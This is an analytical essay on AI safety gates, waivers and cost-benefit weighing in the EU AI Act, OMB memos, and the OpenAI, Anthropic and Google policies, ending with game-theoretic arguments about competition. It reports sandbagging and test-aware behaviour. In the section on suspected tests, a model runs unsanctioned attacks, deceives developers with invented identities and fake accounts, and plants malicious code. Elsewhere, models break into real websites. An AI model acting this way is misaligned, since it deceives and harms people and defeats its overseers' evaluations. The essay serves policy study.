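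Benefits can still influence the decision because the Act does not define "acceptable". A company selling a triage tool might argue that an error rate of 3% is acceptable because nurses make more errors without the tool. That argument weighs the tool against the alternative. Someone else could read "acceptable" as a fixed limit that the tool must meet however useful it is. In most cases the provider judges its own compliance, so its interpretation will often prevail unless an authority intervenes later.

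The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply to most listed uses from August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone this to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. On that timetable, Article 9(5) is not yet binding.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, although models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks such as large-scale cyberattacks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in this class, so compute serves as a first filter, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been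 able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can comply. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it, while Meta refused. The code contains an acceptance step that works roughly like this:

1. The company decides in advance how it will judge whether each systemic risk is acceptable. It defines measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached.
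2. It compares the model with these tiers and leaves a safety margin for errors in the tests and weaknesses in the safeguards.
3. It proceeds only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it adds safeguards, restricts the model or keeps it off the market, and then assesses the risks again.

The acceptance step is a gate based on risk alone. But the company chooses the tiers, so it can weigh benefits when deciding how much risk to accept. A developer that sees great value in its models could set a lenient tier and then apply it strictly. The code requires the company to justify its choice in a report to the EU's AI Office, normally before release. The office can challenge a weak justification, but the company does not need the office's approval first.

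### Vague thresholds

All these gates depend on tests, and the first difficulty is deciding what the tests should measure. OpenAI defines a Critical model in cybersecurity as one that can exploit flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems". If a model breaks into three well-protected systems out of ten, staff could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as many. In biology, they have to decide whether the model gives a novice "meaningful" help.

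In August, OpenAI took more than three weeks to go from being unable to rule out Critical abilities in Astra to concluding that Astra had them. The company partly avoided the problem by acting before it was sure. If other companies treat every doubtful case as a crossed threshold, they will sometimes delay safe models, but they won't need an exact definition to act. The safety margin in the European code works similarly.

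Tests of ability are also better at showing what a model can do than what it can't. If a model fails to break into a browser, the testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time, or the model may have held back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The Preparedness Framework requires testers either to overcome the sandbagging or to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability. Once a model scores 100%, as Astra did, the test can no longer show how much further its abilities go.

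### Models that suspect a test

Alignment tests, like the ones GPT-6.1 failed, have a more serious weakness. Testers want to know how a model behaves when it thinks its actions have real effects, but a capable model may notice that it is in a test.

On 1 September OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it had ignored the bait in every trial. On 28 September, however, Jackson reports that AISI found that in simulations the model carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It invented identities to deceive software developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects.

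Both results may be correct, because the tests differed. OpenAI had built its test around the July break-in, the kind of failure it had just worked to prevent. AISI gave the model other ways to misbehave. A gate of tests for past failures can therefore let through a model that fails in a new way.

AISI's model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, which makes the attacks harder to interpret, because a model might attack a target if it believes nobody can get hurt. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment testing team, still found the behaviour concerning, because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it also attacked targets it had described as real.

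A model's suspicion that it is being tested is more dangerous when the model passes than when it fails. Suppose testers see no misbehaviour in 300 independent trials. For an engineer's protective system, about that many trials without a failure would show with 95% confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time. But if the model suspects a test in 96% of the trials and always behaves well when it does, only the other 12 trials show how it behaves when it doesn't. With the same confidence, 12 trials without misbehaviour rule out only misbehaviour rates above about 22%.

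In the worst case, a model changes its behavior because it suspects a test. But a model can also suspect a test and act as it would have anyway, and it may have the same suspicion in real use. A test that finds no problems does not show which kind of model the testers have. Reading the model's reasoning would help, but only if the model writes out the thoughts that matter and does not adjust them for the reader.

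Developers can avoid part of the problem by watching models do real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described failures that staff found while using a model trained for long tasks. Existing tests had missed these failures, so the company paused access and built new tests from what it learned. This is good evidence for limited use before wide release, but the company can only learn this way by giving an imperfectly tested model some access to its systems.

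OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes three approaches that can compensate for one another's weaknesses: fixed tests, observation during training and use, and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Replaying past work is a useful compromise between a test and real use, since the tasks are real but the model's new actions don't affect anything outside the replay.

Outsiders usually see much less than insiders do. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, notes that independent evaluators have mostly tested models from outside the company before release, although many risks depend on how developers use the models internally. It recommends that evaluators have employee-like access, assess the company continuously, and publish detailed reports at least every three months. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*,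 four groups began such work at the company in November. They can examine the safeguards and monitoring behind a release decision, but access alone does not let them block the release.

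## Waiving, lowering or replacing a gate

The people who run a safety gate can often waive, lower or replace it. A waiver lets one project proceed without meeting the condition, which stays in force for everyone else. A clause in the rules may lower the condition for every project if rivals have no comparable condition. An organisation can also drop the condition and weigh risks against benefits instead. Companies and governments have tried all three with AI. They usually lower or replace a gate because a developer who stops at one may be overtaken by a developer who has none.

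### When a condition that can be set aside is still a gate

We can also test a waiver by raising the expected benefit and checking whether the verdict changes. Suppose a hospital requires every triage tool to send its records to an outside auditor, but its director may waive this if sending them would expose patients' data to theft. A tool's usefulness doesn't affect whether it qualifies for this waiver, so the audit requirement is still a gate. If the director may instead waive the audit for any tool the hospital badly needs, a large enough promised benefit will exempt a tool, so the hospital is weighing costs and benefits.

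Who grants a waiver and who hears about it also matter. Before the *Challenger* accident, a NASA manager repeatedly waived a launch constraint without the top officials' knowledge, so the constraint did not work as a gate in practice.

### Waivers for the US government's own AI

In March 2024 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memo M-24-10, which set rules for how federal agencies use AI. If a system affected people's safety or rights, the agency had to adopt a list of minimum practices for it by December 2024 or stop using it. The Trump administration replaced the memo in April 2025 with M-25-21, which kept much of its structure.

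| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that affects safety or rights | "High-impact" AI, a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety |
| Main practices | Impact assessment, real-world testing, independent evaluation, monitoring, staff training, human oversight, and extra checks for discrimination | Testing before use, impact assessment, monitoring, staff training, human oversight, appeals, and feedback from users and the public |
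| Deadline | December 2024 | April 2026 |
| Must benefits outweigh risks? | Yes, "meaningfully" | No explicit test, but the agency must document the expected benefits and somebody must accept the risk |
| Who may waive a practice | The agency's chief AI officer | The agency's chief AI officer |

The 2024 memo therefore required a system to pass both the gates and a cost-benefit weighing. Without the weighing, an agency may use a system that follows every practice but does little good, which is the opposite of the usual worry about relaxing safety rules. An agency that has to write down a system's benefits may still notice that there are few.

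Both memos allow a waiver on the same two grounds. A chief AI officer may waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights. Safety still comes before benefits in this case, because the system's usefulness is irrelevant. The officer may also waive a practice if following it would unacceptably impede critical agency operations, and this ground does take benefits into account. For example, an agency that relies on an untested system to pay disaster relief might skip the test because the payments are so important. Ordinary convenience is not enough, so the condition works like a constraint in threshold deontology, which holds until the stakes are high enough.

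The chief AI officer must put the reasons in writing, base them on a risk assessment of that system, and report the waiver to OMB within 30 days. Agencies must also publish a summary. These rules make waivers easier to check than NASA's. But the officer is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency, and so has a professional interest in seeing the system used.

Agencies have also avoided the gate by getting extensions. In the inventory published in December 2024, they reported more than 1,700 uses of AI, 227 of which affected safety or rights. OMB had given 206 of those an extension of up to a year. The 2025 memo then set a new deadline, so an agency could run such a system without all the minimum practices for two years after the first memo. OMB can grant an extension without any finding that a minimum practice would do harm, and if most systems get one, the gate has barely taken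 effect.

### Lowering a safeguard because a rival has none

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, which requires safeguards for models that reach the High or Critical threshold, contains a clause about rivals. It applies if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may reduce the safeguards it requires in that area, on three conditions:

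- it judges that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

The clause does not mention expected benefits, so the conditions for weakening safeguards are the same for a model that could cure a disease as for one that writes advertisements. The safeguards are therefore still a gate, but how strict they must be depends on what rivals do, and the clause sets no absolute minimum. If OpenAI's safeguards normally had to stop 95% of attempts at misuse and a rival's stopped 40%, a standard of 50% could satisfy the last condition.

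The first condition depends on marginal risk, the risk a system adds to what other available systems already pose. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 1% with no unprotected model on the market, 3% with one, and 3.2% with two. The second developer adds 0.2 percentage points, because most attackers need only one model, and can argue that its release hardly matters.

Once both models are on sale, the first developer can make the same argument. If either developer withdrew its model, the risk would fall by only 0.2 points, but if both did, it would fall by 2.2. The two marginal risks add up to only 0.4 points, far less than the risk the developers jointly create. Every release can therefore pass a rule based only on marginal risk, even when the market as a whole is very dangerous. OpenAI's requirement that its safeguards be better than the rival's limits this somewhat, since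 two developers applying the same clause could not both lower their safeguards below the other's.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was built on "if-then" commitments. If a model reached a certain level of ability, Anthropic would need a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). As late as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic would have to pause if the safeguards were not ready.

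The commitment has had an escape clause since its first version, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. If Anthropic did so, it would also press the US government to act. From then on, Anthropic could lower its gate in much the same way as OpenAI.

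Anthropic's policy did change what the company built. In May 2025 the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which include automatic filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons, because it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. But Anthropic says the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, though passing did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies end, more powerful models are available.

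The threshold for automating AI research caused similar trouble. Under version 2.2, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but acknowledged that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and its obligation. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it had done some of the work that crossing the threshold would have required. Even so, the timing is awkward for a policy meant to fix the consequences of crossing a threshold in advance.

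### Replacing the commitment with a weighing

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. Catastrophic risk depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

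The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the industry. Anthropic still promises to maintain safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 against biological and chemical weapons. Protection against theft by well-resourced states is now mostly a recommendation. A public roadmap lists further safety goals, which are not binding.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still the current version in early December. Every three to six months, the company must publish a Risk Report on its models, including some that only its staff use. The decision works as follows:

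1. Staff estimate the risk that remains from each kind of threat after safeguards, then the overall risk.
2. They explain whether they believe the benefits justify the risks, and if so why. Anthropic calls this the risk-benefit determination.
3. Colleagues and usually some outsiders comment on the draft.
4. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve the report and decide what to develop or deploy.
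5. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to govern the company.

The risk-benefit determination counts as a weighing under the test for a gate, because a large enough benefit could justify a high risk. The policy sets no level of risk at which the answer must be no.

The process is stricter if Anthropic relies on marginal risk. Suppose it concludes that models like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but wants to continue partly because its contribution to that risk is small. It must then compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, describe the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

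This gives two more bodies the power to refuse when the argument for going ahead is easiest to abuse. The weakness is that the executives who would otherwise decide alone also approve the assessment of how high the risk is, and if they conclude that it is low, they do not need the extra approval. The requirement to share the full report with at least 200 employees, who can report suspected violations anonymously, provides some protection.

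### When Anthropic still promises to delay

An appendix to the policy brings back something close to a gate, but only in certain competitive situations.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will very soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it has a significant lead |
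| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor is close behind and its safeguards are weak or unknown | No commitment to delay |

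The last row, which follows from what the other rows leave out, describes the situation that prompted the rewrite. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix does not cover, but this does not commit it to pausing.

The commitments that involve delay also apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if Anthropic determines that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. In July the company clarified that the second condition is not met if the pace merely stays constant, even if it would have slowed dramatically without AI. A developer could therefore depend heavily on AI to do its research before either commitment took effect.

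### The Risk Reports of 2026

The first Risk Report under the new policy, in February, rated all four threats it covered as low or very low risk. Anthropic concluded that its work so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because that work kept the company in a position to pursue potentially beneficial activities, such as choosing especially beneficial uses of AI, showing that safety practices are practical, and informing the world about AI.

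The second report appeared on 14 August and covered the period up to 15 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the report raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low. The report also disclosed Model 2, which Anthropic used internally and had no plans to release.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* explains how Anthropic's report reaches its misalignment rating. The risk is the total expected harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic divides it into harm from known misalignment, unknown misalignment that appears across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each kind, the risk is p × h × u, where p is the probability that the misalignment occurs, h is the expected harm if it does, and u is the share of that harm that safeguards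 do not prevent. If p were 2%, h were 1,000 and u were 10%, the risk would be 2.

Anthropic's argument for each part is mainly qualitative. For example, it considers unknown widespread misalignment very unlikely, partly because earlier models and its alignment tests showed no sign of it. The separate claims would support a rating of "very low", but the company chose "low" because it might be wrong about some of them. On the other side of the comparison, the August report again discusses the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier AI company.

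So the determination compares a verbal rating of risk with the good that the whole company does, and the two have no common unit. It also allows safety research and advocacy to make up for the risk of a particular model, even if Anthropic could do the same research without that model. Ethicists try to prevent this kind of offsetting in clinical trials. To find out whether Model 2 is worth its risk, one would have to compare the company with and without that model.

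The calculation also depends on accurate estimates. Mowshowitz accepts the formula as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure its parts. The report relies on monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour, and he points out that Anthropic had failed to notice 141,006 test runs in which models had unintended access to the internet, including three in which they broke into real websites. Anthropic found these runs only in a large review after similar events at OpenAI. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons had also been off for 133 million chats with contractors, over eleven months from May 2025. This had the same effect on those chats as waiving the safeguard, though nobody had waived it.

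Outside review has so far been light. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, which evaluates AI models, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. The policy requires a full outside review only if a report covers highly capable models and has significant redactions, or if the trust requests one.

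### Google's revised principles

Google made a similar change a year earlier, with less explanation. Its 2018 AI principles listed applications it would not pursue, such as weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. These were gates, because no benefit could justify an application on the list. Google promised to weigh benefits against risks only for other applications.

In February 2025 Google removed its list of excluded AI applications. The new principles commit it to developing AI where the likely overall benefits substantially exceed the foreseeable risks, with human oversight, testing and respect for international law and human rights. This weighing of benefits and risks is almost unchanged, but it now covers applications that the gates used to exclude. Google referred to global competition for leadership in AI when it announced the revision, and argued that democracies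 should lead.

Google gave up a list of banned applications that was easy to check from outside, because a contract to build a weapon either exists or does not. Anthropic gave up a commitment that depended on ambiguous thresholds and had an escape clause. But Anthropic replaced it with regular public reports on its reasoning, while Google's principles require nothing comparable for the applications it used to rule out. Google DeepMind's separate framework for dangerous abilities still has gates.

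### The competition argument

Two developers each have a powerful model whose safeguards are not ready. Each can pause until the safeguards are ready, or proceed. The figures below are invented, with profit in arbitrary units.

| Cautious developer | Rival | Cautious developer's profit | Rival's profit | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 3 | 3 | 1% |
| Pauses | Proceeds | 0 | 4 | 6% |
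| Proceeds | Pauses | 4 | 0 | 4% |
| Proceeds | Proceeds | 1 | 1 | 5% |

A developer that cares only about profit should proceed whatever the other does, because proceeding earns it 4 instead of 3 if the other pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if the other proceeds. Both therefore proceed and earn 1 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had paused. This prisoner's dilemma explains why companies might abandon their gates, but it doesn't justify doing so.

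Anthropic's argument is about the last column. If the rival proceeds, a cautious developer that pauses raises the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 6%, because the world loses the developer's safety research and influence on the industry. In that case, even a developer with no interest in profit should proceed. But if the rival would pause, the cautious developer should pause too, since that lowers the chance from 4% to 1%. The argument therefore supports making the gate conditional on whether the rival would pause, rather than removing it.

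A developer often does not know what its rival will do. Let q be the chance that the rival pauses. The chance of catastrophe is then 6 − 5q percent if the developer pauses and 5 − q percent if it proceeds, so pausing is safer if q is above 25%. On these figures, a careful developer should sometimes pause even if it thinks its rival will probably proceed. Under Anthropic's policy, by contrast, the company commits to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about competitors.

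The case against pausing alone depends on the 6% figure. If a lone pause would lead to a risk of 4.5% instead, the cautious developer should pause whatever its rival does. Choosing between the two figures requires estimating how much good the developer does by staying in the race, and the developer making that estimate earns more if the answer is 6%.

### Whether Anthropic was right to change its policy

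Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He maintains that they were meant to push developers to build safeguards, to test practices that governments could later require, and to create agreement about the risks. Their main purpose, he says, was never to get one company to pause voluntarily.

Karnofsky thinks a commitment works best when it is ambitious but achievable. The old policy made many teams at Anthropic cooperate on filters that are hard to trick, which he doubts would have happened without it. The policy's next levels seemed to require protection against hackers working for states, and at the time the company's leaders thought models might reach those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build that protection so quickly without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down about as much. RAND, which defined the highest of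 these security standards, considered meeting it "currently not possible".

He also thinks an unachievable gate distorts the evidence. If crossing a threshold would force the company to stop, its staff are under pressure to find that the model has not crossed it. They can describe a danger more honestly if doing so does not commit them to something they consider disastrous. This is a real drawback of gates. But honest reports protect people only if somebody acts on them, and under the new policy that is usually up to the same executives.

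Karnofsky expects that in the current political climate a lone pause would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and recruit. He doubts that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies not far behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity. In the table, a rival that valued a joint pause at only 0.5 would rather race and get 1. Karnofsky thinks a lone pause could be right in some future circumstances, but he does not trust anyone to define them well enough in advance to make a binding promise.

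Williams and Freund initially disliked the change but became more positive as they studied it. They think the collective action problem is real, and that keeping the pause commitment while relying on the escape clause would have encouraged Anthropic to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company was unlikely to keep. They also value the Risk Reports, especially because they cover internal models, and note that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard.

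Williams and Freund worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have caused a scandal, and keeping it would have been a credible warning to governments. A report in which Anthropic calls the risk too high but still defends deployment will not have the same effect. Other companies may copy the weaker commitments without the reports. Williams and Freund also say Anthropic could easily have promised more, such as board approval before it deploys any model above a certain level of ability. They argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, the company should campaign harder for it.

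Some people had also relied on the old commitment, and Williams and Freund find that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that it was binding. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay when it is clearly in the lead, but it has already withdrawn a promise of this kind once, and its board can change the policy again after consulting the trust.

Mowshowitz complains more broadly about changing the rules as models approach them. Since February, Anthropic has revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological weapons. The biological threshold now concerns models that can replace scarce experts, and he worries that this overlooks other ways a model could help. But the revision also made this threshold stricter in one way. The February version referred to weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, while the July version includes weapons that could do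 comparable damage.

Mowshowitz expects developers to alter a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed it even if it hasn't. He approves of many of their recent decisions and thinks a rule can sometimes become more lenient. But he wants companies to honour a threshold even when they believe a particular case shouldn't count, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons why it doesn't. This is a reason to treat a limit as a policy, though doing so means accepting some losses that look foolish at the time. Karnofsky would reply that a company should not accept such losses for a badly chosen limit. A rule that any relaxation applies only to models whose training has not yet begun could satisfy them both. The company could correct a bad limit, but the model that exposed the problem would still be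 held to it.

### Gates that bind every developer

If developers give up a gate because of competition, the obvious remedy is a gate that applies to everyone. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether each case is good enough. Countries would harmonise their standards. Until then, independent auditors could enforce similar standards by agreement. One of the company's goals in its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) is for developers everywhere to follow safe practices, with regulation to enforce them.

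Anthropic's specific proposals have been more contentious. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (October 2026) discussed a leaked draft of an AI bill by the company. He found it stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the bill it was based on. He did not find it clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state law. A shared gate can leave people less protected if it replaces stricter local ones.

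OpenAI's leaders have moved in the same direction. In late 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed shared gates, following the company's September call for compulsory safety documents. Support from both companies matters because each has said it might have to relax its own safeguards because of what rivals do.

Whether any such proposal answers the competition argument depends first on enforcement. In the table, a developer gains 1 by proceeding, whatever the other does, so a fine of more than 1 would make pausing the better choice for both if it were certain to be imposed. If inspectors catch only a quarter of violations, the fine has to exceed 4. A rival that gets 0.5 from a joint pause gains 3.5 more by proceeding while the other pauses, so the fine must exceed 3.5 if detection is certain and 14 if inspectors catch a quarter of violations. A voluntary agreement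 with no penalty does not change these payoffs, though it may make each developer more confident that the other will pause.

The gate also has to cover rivals that could overtake a developer while it waits. If American law binds every American developer and a foreign competitor is six months behind, the law can delay a release by up to about six months before that competitor catches up and competition is again a reason to release. That may be enough time to repair a safeguard, but not to build protection that takes years. A longer delay would require an international agreement and a way to verify compliance.

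A shared gate deals well with marginal risk where it applies. When two unprotected models are on sale, neither developer can reduce the danger much by withdrawing its own, but a rule that removes both lowers the yearly chance of an attack from 3.2% to 1%. Regulators can count that whole reduction as a benefit of the rule, while a single company deciding on its own release cannot.

Competition might make a developer unable to keep a strict standard alone, and a shared gate removes that excuse. Legislators would still have to choose how safe a model must be, who judges the evidence, and whether anyone may grant a waiver and on what grounds. If they allowed a waiver whenever a model was important to national competitiveness, they would be lowering the shared gate for the same reason companies lowered their own.
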